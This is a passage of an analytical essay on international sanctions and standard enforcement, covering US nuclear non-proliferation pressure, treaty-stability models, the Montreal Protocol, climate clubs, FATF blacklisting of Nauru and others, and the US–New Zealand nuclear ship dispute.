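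Miller's best evidence is that dependence on the United States became a stronger predictor of nuclear restraint after 1976, once the threat of sanctions was credible. Dependent states may have other reasons to do without a bomb, such as American protection, but many had those reasons before 1976 too.

American sanctions in 1977 and 1978 failed to stop Pakistan's nuclear programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help and gave it military aid while the programme continued. Miller thinks that a better offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have persuaded Pakistan to stop.

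Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* is more pessimistic. It reviews American pressure on Pakistan, South Korea and Iran, and on West Germany's nuclear deal with Brazil, and concludes that optimism about dissuading such countries was misplaced. But its cases fall between 1972 and 1980, and most of the pressure came before the new laws or soon after them, so they are a better guide to what the United States could do without a credible threat than with one.

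Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers, pointed out that Miller often inferred what governments believed from what they did. Taiwan may have taken early American threats seriously and continued regardless, because it feared the United States would abandon it anyway or because it thought it could keep the programme secret. Miller agreed he needed more evidence from inside the governments under pressure, and said secrecy and language barriers had made it hard to get.

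### The law or the example?

If the other states were responding to the law itself, a coalition could announce an automatic penalty and might never have to impose it. But if they were responding to the punishment of particular states, sparing the first refuser would be much more dangerous.

Miller's results cannot show whether using sanctions, as distinct from legislating for them, deterred later programmes. In his theory, either one can make a threat credible, and the United States adopted both in the late 1970s, so a comparison of the years before and after measures their combined effect. Comparing states does not separate the two effects either, because dependent states had the most to fear both from the law and from seeing it applied to another state.

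The pressure on South Korea and Taiwan is the most likely to have influenced other American partners, because both were partners too and punishing them would have hurt American interests. In the reputation models, a punishment that hurts the sanctioner reveals more about it than an easy one. But much of the pressure on both was private, and governments that never heard of it could not have learned from it. The sanctions on Pakistan were public, so they could have deterred others even though Pakistan continued its programme.

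A better test would hold the law constant and measure whether states were less likely to start a programme soon after the United States had punished a similar state. Only two programmes began after 1980, too few for such a test. Government archives could show whether leaders who decided against a bomb had discussed the law, a particular case or neither. The current evidence supports crediting deterrence to the combination of the law and its occasional use by the United States, rather than to either alone.

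### Other reasons for restraint

Any rival explanation has to account for both the timing of the decline and its concentration among states with close American ties. One obvious candidate is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann suspected that Miller's before-and-after comparison might partly reflect the treaty's effect. The treaty took effect in 1970, only six years before the first of the new laws, so the two effects are hard to separate. Miller replied that the treaty alone had not been enough, since four states started programmes in those six years. When he included treaty membership and dependence in one model, both lowered the odds that a state would pursue a bomb.

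But West Germany, Japan, South Korea, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil did not ratify the treaty at first. Its influence may have grown as they and others joined, at about the same time as the sanctions laws took effect. Miller accepts that this is possible but gives the United States some of the credit, because it pressed countries to ratify.

Andrew Coe drew attention to the Soviet Union's role. He and Jane Vaynman had argued in 2015 that the two superpowers colluded to stop all other states from getting the bomb. In their account, if the United States let its allies have the bomb, the Soviet Union would let its own allies have it too. Neither side would gain much of an advantage, and both would lose influence over states that no longer needed their protection. Miller disputes part of their history of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty came about, especially the importance they give to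 France's bomb.

Collusion between the superpowers may explain why American sanctions were so effective, but not why restraint increased in the late 1970s, since the two had agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, point out that sanctions have less force if the target can turn to another great power to replace what it has lost. A South Korean or Taiwanese government that lost American support could hardly have turned to Moscow. Soviet opposition to the spread of nuclear weapons may therefore have been more a condition for the success of sanctions than a competing explanation.

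States may also have held back because they couldn't get the technology. In the mid-1970s the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, a statistical study of civilian nuclear cooperation, found that states receiving nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire bombs, so restricting supplies could plausibly have helped limit their spread.

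The reviewers disagreed about how the suppliers' controls affected Miller's argument. Macdonald said the controls made the effect of American sanctions hard to isolate. Jayita Sarkar, a historian, thought they had worked badly, because European governments and firms wanted to sell and much of the equipment had civilian as well as military uses. Miller replied that supply controls would not explain why restraint was greatest among American partners, since the Soviet Union, Japan and the main European exporters also belonged to the suppliers' group. He also noted that European allies had exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, but found no clear cases of government-backed transfers from Europe afterwards. He credits American pressure as well as the suppliers' group. But if such exports did stop, some states may have held back simply because they had lost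 their supplier.

Security guarantees are harder to rule out. Bleek and Lorber found that a promise of nuclear protection reduces a state's incentive to build its own weapons, according to Gartzke and Kroenig's introduction to a collection of statistical studies. Miller's measure of dependence includes American troops, and a state that hosts them has more to lose from a break with Washington and also less need of a bomb. A change in the law should affect only the fear of that break, so the timing is very important to his case. Even so, the two motives reinforce each other, because withdrawing protection was one of the most serious penalties the United States could threaten.

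Of these explanations, the threat of sanctions best fits both the timing and the pattern across states. It is harder to defend the claim that the threat explains most of the decline. It probably worked as well as it did because the treaty defined the offence, exporters became more careful, and the Soviet Union also wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

### Would more states have followed?

The sanctions could prevent a cascade only if one was likely, and American intelligence analysts quickly changed their minds about whether it was. In 1963 they judged that India probably would not start a weapons programme if China tested a bomb. Soon after China tested one in October 1964, they put the chances that India would seek nuclear weapons at better than even. Miller argues that the Chinese and Indian tests made American officials more afraid that one new nuclear state would lead to others,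 and that this fear led them to replace a case-by-case policy with a general one.

Miller argues that scholars have been too quick to dismiss the fear of "nuclear dominoes", in which one state's acquisition of nuclear weapons leads others to seek them. Only India acquired an arsenal in response to China's test, but he attributes this largely to American efforts to stop other states from doing the same.

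Coe draws a different lesson from the same history and thinks the domino effect, in which each new nuclear state makes the next more likely, was modest. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and Israel had followed the United States in acquiring the bomb, and India had tested a device. The United States could still stop most other states from acquiring it, which should have become impossible if the effect were strong.

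Sanctions could be useful under both accounts, because each additional nuclear state would be so dangerous that even slightly reducing the chance of one could be very valuable. A coalition that punishes a small actor for refusing safety norms cannot assume the same benefit, since the harm it prevents may be much smaller. Coe's point also suggests that a norm can survive several refusals if the sanctioner keeps punishing later ones.

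### Israel, Pakistan and India

Sarkar concluded that the United States meant its policy to be universal but applied it selectively, and she listed several exceptions. The United States did little about India's nuclear ambitions in 1966. After Congress tightened the rules in 1978, President Carter used waivers to keep sending India nuclear fuel. The United States also tolerated Pakistan's programme during the war in Afghanistan, and it stayed publicly silent after an alleged 1979 nuclear test by South Africa with Israeli help.

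Miller acknowledged the exceptions but thought the change in policy was real. Before 1964 the United States rarely threatened sanctions, considered helping France acquire the bomb, and offered nuclear aid to Britain and France once they had it. Afterwards it threatened and punished even allies, and when an ally did acquire the bomb, the United States did not help it develop its arsenal.

Israel's case did less damage to the norm than it might have because Israel acquired its weapons in secret. Miller argues that a secret arsenal leaves other states unsure of a country's capabilities and intentions, and keeps the issue out of politics. By the same logic, sparing an actor that refuses openly harms the norm more than failing to act on a refusal few people can confirm.

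India and Pakistan openly rejected non-proliferation norms by testing nuclear weapons in May 1998. The United States imposed sanctions on both but soon began to relax them, as the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) describes. In 1998 Congress let the president waive many of the sanctions for a year, though not those on military aid, arms sales and exports with both civilian and military uses. In 1999 it gave him authority to waive all of the main nuclear sanctions indefinitely. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, allowed its members to sell India civilian nuclear technology, even though India had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons.

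A penalty that ends early deters less, even if it is certain to begin. In the invented example, suppose the loss of 15 is spread evenly over ten years. A dependent state that expects a waiver after two years would expect to lose only 3, so it would start its programme, since it values the bomb at 10. India's precedent is less clear, because it gained access to the civilian nuclear market 34 years after its first test but only ten years after its open tests in 1998. Another government could find that delay either discouraging or tolerable.

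The waivers did not visibly prompt a surge of new nuclear weapons programmes. In his 2019 reply, Miller wrote that no country firmly aligned with the United States had started one since the late 1970s. This is some evidence that a norm can survive when the sanctioner spares a few favoured states. But most other states had no reason to expect the treatment that Pakistan and India received. Pakistan bordered Afghanistan during a war in which the United States needed its help, and India was a large country that Washington wanted as a partner.

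America's closest partners are the bystanders best placed to ask for an exemption, and the United States has made little recent use of the threat of sanctions against them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), it has not had to sanction a partner government for pursuing nuclear weapons since 1998. South Koreans have meanwhile begun to discuss acquiring them. In April 2023 the United States agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear matters and to send strategic forces to the region more visibly, while South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build a bomb. Anderson and colleagues see this as a sign that the United States now has to offer more for the same restraint. However, they emphasise North Korea's growing arsenal as the cause and do not blame the waivers.

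The exemptions may have damaged reassurance more than deterrence. States that gave up the option of a bomb and accepted inspections were promised civilian nuclear trade in return, and India later got much of that trade while keeping its bomb. Those states could reasonably feel cheated, but Miller's results don't measure whether they did, or whether that made them less willing to help enforce the norm.

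### Sanctions that continue after a state complies

A sanction gives a state a reason to comply only if the state expects to be better off by complying. If it expects punishment either way, the threat loses force however severe the punishment is. Suppose a state puts its chance of sanctions at p if it builds a bomb and q if it does not, and sanctions would cost it S. The expected loss that it can avoid through restraint is

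(p − q) × S.

For a dependent state in the example, p is 0.8 and S is 15. If q is zero, restraint saves the state 12, more than the 10 it would gain from a bomb. If q is 0.2, restraint saves only 9, so the state starts a programme. The threat no longer deters the state once q exceeds about 0.13.

In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the American think tank CNAS, Miller argued that the United States had made this problem worse for three decades. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but severe sanctions stayed in place, and the United States invaded in 2003. A 1994 agreement froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years, during which Washington repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised. North Korea then began a secret enrichment programme, and the United States abandoned the agreement. Libya gave up its programme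 in 2003 in exchange for sanctions relief and informal security assurances, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was complying.

Of these cases, Iraq and Iran fit the argument best, since both faced sanctions after doing much of what the sanctions were meant to achieve. North Korea fits less well because it had violated the spirit of its agreement. Libya did receive sanctions relief, and its leader fell after a civil war that had little to do with nuclear weapons, so its experience is a reason to distrust promises of safety more than promises to lift sanctions. All four were also American adversaries, and a government on good terms with Washington may not see their treatment as much of a guide to its own.

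Miller suggested that presidents consult Congress more closely before making such agreements, so that the next administration would be less likely to abandon them. He also wanted sanctions relief to arrive quickly, with government export credits if necessary, because banks and companies may otherwise stay away even after a government lifts its sanctions. His most difficult proposal was to put nuclear weapons ahead of other disputes, which could mean lifting some sanctions imposed for other reasons.

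The waivers for India and Pakistan and the renewed sanctions on Iran both made penalties depend less on whether a state complied, although the first policy seems too lenient and the second too harsh. India and Pakistan kept their weapons and had sanctions lifted, while Iran limited its programme and had sanctions reimposed. Lifting sanctions strengthens the threat if the refuser has complied, but weakens it if the refuser has changed nothing.

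American sanctions have also become easier to withstand. Anderson and colleagues report that by 2022 Iran was selling more oil to China than in 2017, when American sanctions did not cover those sales. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Iran and North Korea now have the kind of powerful partner that South Korea and Taiwan lacked in the 1970s.

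Later events in Iran are a poor test of Miller's warning. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019, a year after the United States left it. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the earlier United Nations sanctions returned that September, and by 2026 the United States and Iran were at war. Other governments could conclude that seeking a bomb invites attack. They could also compare Iran with North Korea, which kept its weapons and has not been attacked, and decide that an unfinished programme leaves a state more exposed to attack than a finished one. Sanctions would then have little influence on a state that thought it could build a weapon quickly.

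## Does the threat of losing market access keep states inside a common standard?

The United States could decide alone whether to sanction South Korea or Pakistan. A group of states that shares a standard has a harder task, because any member can leave and the rest need a penalty they will all keep applying. Some groups have restricted access to their own markets. The ozone treaty of 1987 limited trade with states outside it, and the body that sets rules against money laundering publishes a list of states whose banks others should treat with caution. That list is a closer match than the nuclear cases to the problem of a small refuser, since some of the places on it had only a few thousand inhabitants.

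### Why doing less is a weak threat

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties would survive if every state were free to leave. He called a treaty stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In a simple version of his model, few treaties are stable.

Suppose twenty identical states each decide how much pollution to cut. Every unit that anyone cuts is worth 1 to each of the twenty, and cutting q units costs a state q²/2. A state that considers only itself cuts 1 unit, since cutting further would add more to its costs than to its benefits. Treaty members also consider the benefits to each other, so if k states join, each cuts k units. Each state's net benefit is 20 − 0.5 = 19.5 with no treaty and 400 − 200 = 200 if all twenty join.

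Now one of the twenty leaves. The other nineteen have one fewer member to consider, so they cut 19 units each instead of 20, and the leaver cuts 1. The leaver loses 38 because total cuts have fallen from 400 to 362, but it saves 199.5 in costs. In general, a member gains by leaving if

(k² − 1)/2 > 2(k − 1),

which is true whenever k is above 3. No treaty with more than three members is stable, and a treaty of three leaves each member only 2 better off than no treaty at all. Full cooperation would have left them 180.5 better off.

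The nineteen couldn't credibly threaten to stop their extra cuts altogether if anyone left, because they would get 19.5 each by carrying out the threat and 181.5 each by continuing without the leaver. A state that did believe the threat would stay, since leaving would reduce its payoff from 200 to 19.5. The limit of three on the size of a stable treaty depends on the cost and benefit curves. With other curves Barrett found larger stable treaties, but mostly where cooperation could add little to what states would do anyway.

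The penalty in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar weakness. A state that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 percent. The penalty therefore relied on the state to carry it out, and the state could leave the treaty instead. Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in December 2011.

### How a trade ban changes the incentive to join

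The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, penalized states outside it by requiring its members to restrict trade with them. A year after the treaty took effect, members had to stop importing the chemicals from those states. Restrictions followed on exports and on products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

The ban makes the choice of each state depend on how many others have joined. Suppose that joining costs each of twenty states 6, and that trade in the affected goods with any one other state is worth 0.5. An outsider loses its trade with every member. A member pays the 6 and loses its trade with every outsider. Leaving aside any benefit from a healthier ozone layer, the losses are:

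| Other states already inside | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 13 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 19 | 9.5 | 6 |

In Barrett's first model, each extra member made leaving the agreement more tempting. With a trade ban on non-members, each extra member makes leaving less tempting, so the agreement can end up with every state inside or none. In this version of the model, a state does better to stay out while fifteen or fewer others are inside, and better to join once there are sixteen. The danger is that no state joins, because the first few would lose by doing so. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it.

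A ban like this works particularly well against a small refuser. The last state outside loses 9.5, while each of the nineteen members loses only 0.5 by refusing to trade with it. Members also had a selfish reason to apply the ban, because without it factories might have moved to states outside the treaty and undone the members' own cuts. The treaty required every member to take part, so leaving the punishment to others (second-order free riding) would have been a breach.

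The treaty also let members trade with an outsider that could show it was meeting the limits. A state could therefore avoid the penalty without signing. Penalizing a state for exceeding the limits is easier to justify than penalizing it for not signing.

Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and the members hardly ever had to use the trade ban. This is consistent with the threat having worked, but states also had other reasons to join. From 1990 a fund paid the extra costs of developing countries, and China and India joined only after rich states had agreed to it. Chemical companies found substitutes sooner than many had expected. For a rich country, the expected reduction in skin cancer was worth far more than the cost of giving up the chemicals. Barrett thought the trade ban mattered a great deal, but he also gave the fund credit, and it is impossible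 to tell from the history how many states would have joined with only the ban or only the fund.

### Nordhaus's climate club

William Nordhaus applied the same idea to carbon emissions in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He preferred this to a tariff based on the carbon in each product, because that carbon is hard to measure and such a tariff would miss the many emissions from goods and services a country doesn't export.

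Nordhaus simulated 15 regions under carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no club that made substantial cuts was stable. At the lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few percent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff attracted few.

If each further ton of emissions is steadily more expensive to avoid, doubling the carbon price roughly quadruples the cost of complying, but the tariff still costs a country outside the standard the same amount. So a tariff large enough to keep countries in a mild standard may be far too small to keep them in a strict one.

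In the model, members gain from a small tariff because it pushes down the prices they pay for imports, so such a club has no trouble finding states willing to punish. But Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and he wanted changes in trade law to prevent retaliation. That assumption is safer for a small outsider, which could do little harm by retaliating, than for a large one. His results come only from simulations. Banking offers the longest record of how states respond when a group threatens their access to markets.

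### Four hundred banks in one wooden building

The G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. Its standards now also cover terrorist financing, and some proposals for governing AI use it as a model. The FATF is not based on a treaty. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) describes it as a body of 65 people in Paris with 39 voluntary members, whose recommendations reach more than 200 economies through regional offshoots.

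For its first ten years, FATF had no regular way to punish anyone. When two members fell badly short, Austria by allowing anonymous bank accounts and Turkey by failing to make money laundering a crime, it used letters, visits and the threat of expulsion. It acted faster against non-members. In 2000 it drew up 25 criteria, reviewed a number of jurisdictions in about four months, and published a list of those it judged uncooperative. The list included Nauru, Niue, the Cook Islands, Dominica, the Bahamas, Liechtenstein and Russia. FATF named eight more in 2001.

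Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, was the extreme case. It had licensed about 400 offshore banks, all with the same small wooden building as their address. A Russian central bank official estimated that some $70 billion had left Russia through them in 1998 alone. FATF wanted Nauru to make money laundering a crime, require banks to report suspicious transactions, and deal with the shell banks. Nauru fits only half of the definition of a small actor, because it could hardly hurt the states that punished it but its banks were harmful.

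The pressure on Nauru increased in stages. The United States warned its banks about the island in July 2000 and again in January 2002, according to FinCEN (2008), the US Treasury's financial crimes office. Between the two warnings, Nauru passed a law that FATF judged inadequate, and in December 2001 FATF called on its members to take countermeasures, mainly closer checks on transactions with the island. A year later the US Treasury named Nauru a "primary money laundering concern", and in 2003 it proposed to bar Nauru's banks from holding accounts at US banks.

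Nauru yielded in 2004 and let the offshore licences expire with no possibility of renewal. Its law now made money laundering a crime and required suspicious transactions to be reported. FATF withdrew its countermeasures that October and removed Nauru from the list on 13 October 2005. A month later, a Nauruan minister said Australian banks were interested in coming back (RNZ, *Nauru says Australian banks set to return*, 2005). The American measures lasted until 2008.

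Nauru held out for a year and a half while it was listed without countermeasures, then for more than two years after countermeasures began. It changed course after the United States threatened to cut it off from the dollar. Listing alone evidently wasn't enough to persuade a government that earned money from shell banks and had few other banks to protect. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama, which had large legitimate financial industries, changed their laws and left the list within a year. As with the nuclear sanctions, the states that depended most on the sanctioners' goodwill gave in soonest.

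FATF stopped adding names to this list after 2002 and removed the last one in 2006. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had refused to work with FATF while the process continued, and it was hard to justify treating outsiders so much more harshly than members. The current system, which dates from 2007 with later changes, covers members and outsiders alike. FATF puts states that have promised to fix serious failings on a "grey list" and those it considers uncooperative or most dangerous on a "black list". Iran and North Korea have been on the black list for almost all of that time. Zerden reports that at least eighteen formal American allies have been on the grey list, so it is hard to argue that FATF targets only weak states.

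Many states have acted without waiting for FATF to list them. Governments hire consultants to prepare for its reviews, and officials in Thailand and the Philippines pushed for reform because they feared the list. The political scientist Jason Sharman quotes one official who compared the prospect of being blacklisted to "a gun to the head". But the early years are poor evidence that punishing one state deters others. After the attacks of September 2001, the United Nations Security Council required every state to make terrorist financing a crime, and the United States gained new powers over foreign banks. Nauru's example was therefore only one of several reasons for states to tighten their laws in 2002.

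### Does listing hurt?

FATF asks for countermeasures only against states on the black list. For other listed states, any punishment comes from banks. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that banks use the list to identify risky states and move money elsewhere. She found that after states were listed, the amount their banks owed abroad fell, by about 14 percent according to later work. She also found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing.

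The costs then create political pressure. A talk at UCLA on the list described payment delays and higher charges for banks, firms and private individuals. In her later book, which Zerden reviews, Morse shows local bankers pressing their governments to pass the laws that FATF wants. She also points out that listed states cannot lobby FATF to make the banks stop, because FATF never told the banks to act. Each bank avoids listed states to protect itself, which gets round the problem of who will bear the burden of punishment.

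A 2024 reanalysis disputed the first step of this argument. Morse's model had used only ten of the 47 listed countries because of missing data. When the researchers dropped the control variables to include all 47, the fall shrank to less than 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant. They also tested portfolio investment, foreign direct investment and World Bank aid, and with a newer statistical method they found no significant effect on any of the four kinds of flow.

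Their interviews suggested that the effect may be missing because banks consult many other sources. One compliance officer said his bank's catalogue of lists ran to 35 pages, with about twelve lists on each. Specialist companies also sell banks detailed profiles of individual customers, which are much more precise than a listing of a whole country. A group of large international banks uses a questionnaire of 107 questions to assess other banks, and none of the questions is about FATF's lists. But the researchers held only seven interviews, almost all about Western institutions, so the interviews are more useful for explaining why an effect is missing than for proving that it is.

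The reanalysis called the system a "rational myth", a sociological term for a procedure that people accept because it looks efficient, without checking whether it works. On this account, states change their laws because they believe being listed will hurt them, and their reforms make the belief look justified. Years earlier, a German treasury official had said that states feared the list. He replied "It's simply believed" when asked for a case in which it had damaged an economy.

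With the newer method, the change in banks' foreign liabilities plausibly ranges from a fall of about 35 percent to a rise of about 26 percent, so Morse's estimate of a 14 percent fall is well within the range. The simpler regression on all 47 countries is more precise and would rule out a fall of more than about 6 percent, but it uses the kind of method that the newer one was meant to replace. The results give good reason to doubt that Morse's estimate applies to listed states in general, but much weaker reason to conclude that listing does no harm.

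Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They studied 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, and found that inflows of money fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Using a second method, they looked for a sudden change when FATF published its decision and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Outflows changed less, and not as consistently. Collin, Cook and Soramäki had earlier found the same asymmetry in payment messages between banks. Listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer.

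Some of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. Suppose a state's banks owe foreigners an amount equal to 160 percent of quarterly GDP. If quarterly inflows fall by 2 percent of quarterly GDP, that total is only 1.25 percent lower after three months than it would otherwise be, and 5 percent lower after a year. A study of the total could easily miss an effect that is clear in the inflows. The reanalysis also tested foreign direct investment, which responds slowly to almost any change.

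FATF publishes its decisions on a known date, but Lagarda and Verastegui's data are quarterly, so anything else that happened in the same quarter could affect their estimate. They also could not see money that moved to informal transfers or cryptocurrency, so the loss to the whole economy may be smaller than the loss to its banks. They found the drop concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in economies more open to trade and capital, which could explain why an average across all listed states is so unstable.

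*No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, addresses a different question, which is what happens after FATF evaluates a country, whether or not FATF lists that country. FATF sets the schedule years ahead, so the timing of an evaluation has little to do with a country's economic prospects. In the four years after an evaluation, trade with other countries fell by 3.7 percent and foreign direct investment rose by 8.1 percent.

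The rise in investment is consistent with the finding that listing reduces inflows, because most evaluated states are never listed, and investors may like a country that has cleaned up its banks while avoiding one that FATF has named. But the rise means fear of being listed is only one possible motive for reform. Trade also fell less when a country's rules moved closer to those of its trading partners. A state therefore has more reason to adopt the standard when its partners already have, as in the trade-ban example, even if nobody threatens it.

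### Can a threat work if it does no harm?

States can have reason to fear listing even if it does little harm to those listed, because of the same selection effect that complicates the nuclear record. The states with most to lose tend to reform before the list comes out, so the harm to listed states understates the harm that the others escaped. The reanalysis argued that its design avoids this problem because banks, not governments, decide where money goes. That accounts for how banks respond, but not for which states end up on the list.

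The threat is also stronger against states that haven't been listed than against those that have. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows returned after delisting, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. An unlisted state can therefore avoid the whole loss by complying in time, while a listed state that reforms recovers only part of it. A coalition that relies on private firms to punish can't fully lift the penalty, which helps deter other states but weakens the target's reason to give way.

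Even if the sceptics are right that listing does almost nothing, it can still deter states for as long as they believe it does harm. Whether that belief lasts depends on what they see happen to states that refuse. The belief is separate from the sanctioner's reputation for enforcement, because states may be sure that the sanctioner will act and still be unsure whether listing will hurt.

Say that complying costs a bystander 3.5, that it has a 0.7 chance of being listed if it refuses, and that it thinks there is a 0.8 chance that listing hurts, in which case it loses 10. Economies are noisy, so a refuser might look healthy even if listing hurts (with probability 0.3) and might look sick even if it doesn't (with probability 0.1). By Bayes' rule, the bystander's belief then changes as follows:

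| What the bystander has seen | Belief that listing hurts | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 5.6 |
| One listed refuser that looks healthy | 0.57 | 4.0 |
| Two that look healthy | 0.31 | 2.2 |
| One that looks healthy, then one in trouble | 0.90 | 6.3 |

The bystander keeps complying after seeing one refuser do well, but stops after seeing two. Seeing a single refuser in trouble more than restores its fear, even if the trouble had nothing to do with the list. A belief like this can therefore persist despite a fair amount of contrary evidence, especially when bystanders blame the list for any crisis that follows it.

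Few cases show clearly what happens to a state that refuses FATF's standards. Most listed states promise reform and leave within a few years, and the median stay between 2010 and 2020 was about three and a half years. Iran and North Korea have refused for much longer, but they face so many other sanctions that nobody could isolate the list's effect. The United Arab Emirates, which FATF grey-listed in March 2022, came closer to showing that a listed state can prosper, because Dubai's property market boomed while the country was on the list. Its government still worked to get off the list and succeeded in February 2024. It may have feared later economic harm or disliked being grouped with the other listed states.

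None of these states refused openly and prospered under the list alone. A small actor is the most likely to do so, because a coalition may choose an easy, symbolic penalty for it. If the actor then carries on comfortably, bystanders learn that the penalty is weak, which they might never have found out if the coalition had only threatened it. A coalition that doubts its penalty will hurt is therefore safer threatening it than using it on an actor with nothing to lose.

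### Laws that nobody applies

States may also do less to avoid the list than it appears. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs*, reports that 96 percent of states comply or largely comply with FATF's instruction to make money laundering a crime. But banks are much less careful about checking their customers, the step that should stop dirty money. Leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank showed staff helping clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers revealed similar failures elsewhere.

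Researchers have tested compliance with FATF's rules by posing as suspicious customers, and firms often gave them the service they asked for. In one version, the researchers mentioned the rules and asked the firm to break them, which made no significant difference to the replies. Wealthy countries, including some that run the system, were among the least compliant.

A sanction led Nauru to change its law, but closing the island's shell banks did not put all of them out of business. About three years after the American designation, ICC's *Black listed Nauru banks re emerging* warned that some had reappeared and were trying to disguise where they came from.

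Passing a law without enforcing it is attractive because it takes little effort. Suppose that a state loses 1 unit by passing a law, 6 by passing it and enforcing it properly, and 10 by being listed. If assessors read only the text of the law, every state will pass it without enforcing it. A state gains by enforcing the law only if the chance that assessors notice a lack of enforcement, times 10, is more than the extra 5 units lost through enforcement, so assessors must catch more than half of the states that don't enforce it. A heavier penalty would lower that proportion, but no penalty will make states enforce the law if assessors never look beyond its text.

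FATF has moved toward judging states by results. Its third round of reviews, from 2004 to 2014, mainly assessed whether states had adopted the right rules. The fourth added 11 measures of whether the rules worked, and the fifth, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on results. States seem to respond to being assessed. Fracassi and colleagues found that more than 85 percent of the improvement in compliance came during the three years when FATF was assessing a country, rather than in the roughly seven years between assessments.

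They also found that evaluated countries detected 31 percent more cases of money laundering, so governments were using their laws, though some may have pursued more cases to impress the assessors. They found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud. Fracassi and colleagues warn against reading this as failure, because the crime data are poor, four years is a short time, and better policing can raise recorded crime even as actual crime falls. Morse left the effect on illicit money for others to study, which Zerden regrets.

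If the sanctioner lifts the penalty as soon as a small refuser passes a law, other states learn that passing a law is enough, and those that had been putting in the full 6 have a reason to cut back to 1. The number of states inside the standard would not change if they did.

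## What do others do when the small refuser is punished and does not give way?

Nauru gave in once the threat to its banks became serious. New Zealand in the 1980s and Lithuania in the 2020s also faced punishment from a much larger state, but both held out for years. In each case the larger state was at least partly trying to warn others, so the two disputes offer some evidence of how other states behave when the target resists.

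The United States wanted its allies to admit its warships without asking whether they carried nuclear weapons, and China wants other governments to avoid treating Taiwan as a state. Neither norm was a safety standard, and many New Zealanders thought refusing the American one made them safer. The cases are useful here for how bystanders reacted, whatever the norms' merits.

### The ships New Zealand turned away

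David Lange's Labour Party won New Zealand's election in July 1984 on an anti-nuclear platform. The US Navy never confirmed or denied that a ship was carrying nuclear weapons, so a rule that admitted only ships known to carry none excluded the whole fleet. On 4 February 1985 Lange's government refused a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan.

The ANZUS treaty of 1951 had joined Australia, New Zealand and the United States in a defensive alliance. American officials cancelled exercises with New Zealand, stopped sharing intelligence with it and deferred arms sales. In June 1986 George Shultz, the secretary of state, met Lange and told reporters, "We part company as friends, but we part company" (*U.S. to End Defense of N. Zealand*, Los Angeles Times). The United States formally suspended its obligation to defend New Zealand that August.

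Shultz had never expected these measures to be enough to change New Zealand's policy, as he told President Reagan in a memo of 21 February 1985, now in the Reagan Library's *ANZUS* files. He hoped they would build support in New Zealand for a change and also make the ban less attractive to copy "in other, more critical areas". He thought they might help governments such as Australia's, which cooperated with the United States and faced anti-nuclear opponents at home. Those who impose sanctions seldom record so clearly that they intend to influence third parties.

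The United States lost little by sanctioning New Zealand. In December 1985 a Pentagon official said the United States needed neither New Zealand's four frigates nor its ports, but "we want to remind allies that a treaty is a treaty", according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive. Some of the burden fell on Australia, which had not refused anything. Its cabinet worried that New Zealand's exclusion from exercises and American intelligence would create new threats and costs for Australia's security, according to the NZ Herald.

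New Zealand lost military benefits but kept its trade. The punishment was partly meant to impress other countries, but the risk of offending them was a reason to keep it mild. The White House's *United States Policy toward the New Zealand Government* (1985) told departments not to impose economic sanctions, or appear to. The commander of the Pacific Fleet wanted to go further and withdraw New Zealand's landing rights in Honolulu. State Department officials replied that more pressure might aggravate a worldwide "nuclear allergy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Scolds New Zealand on Nuclear Ban*. Shultz's memo also warned of a backlash in other countries against the United States and the governments that cooperated with it.

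### Australia, Japan and Denmark

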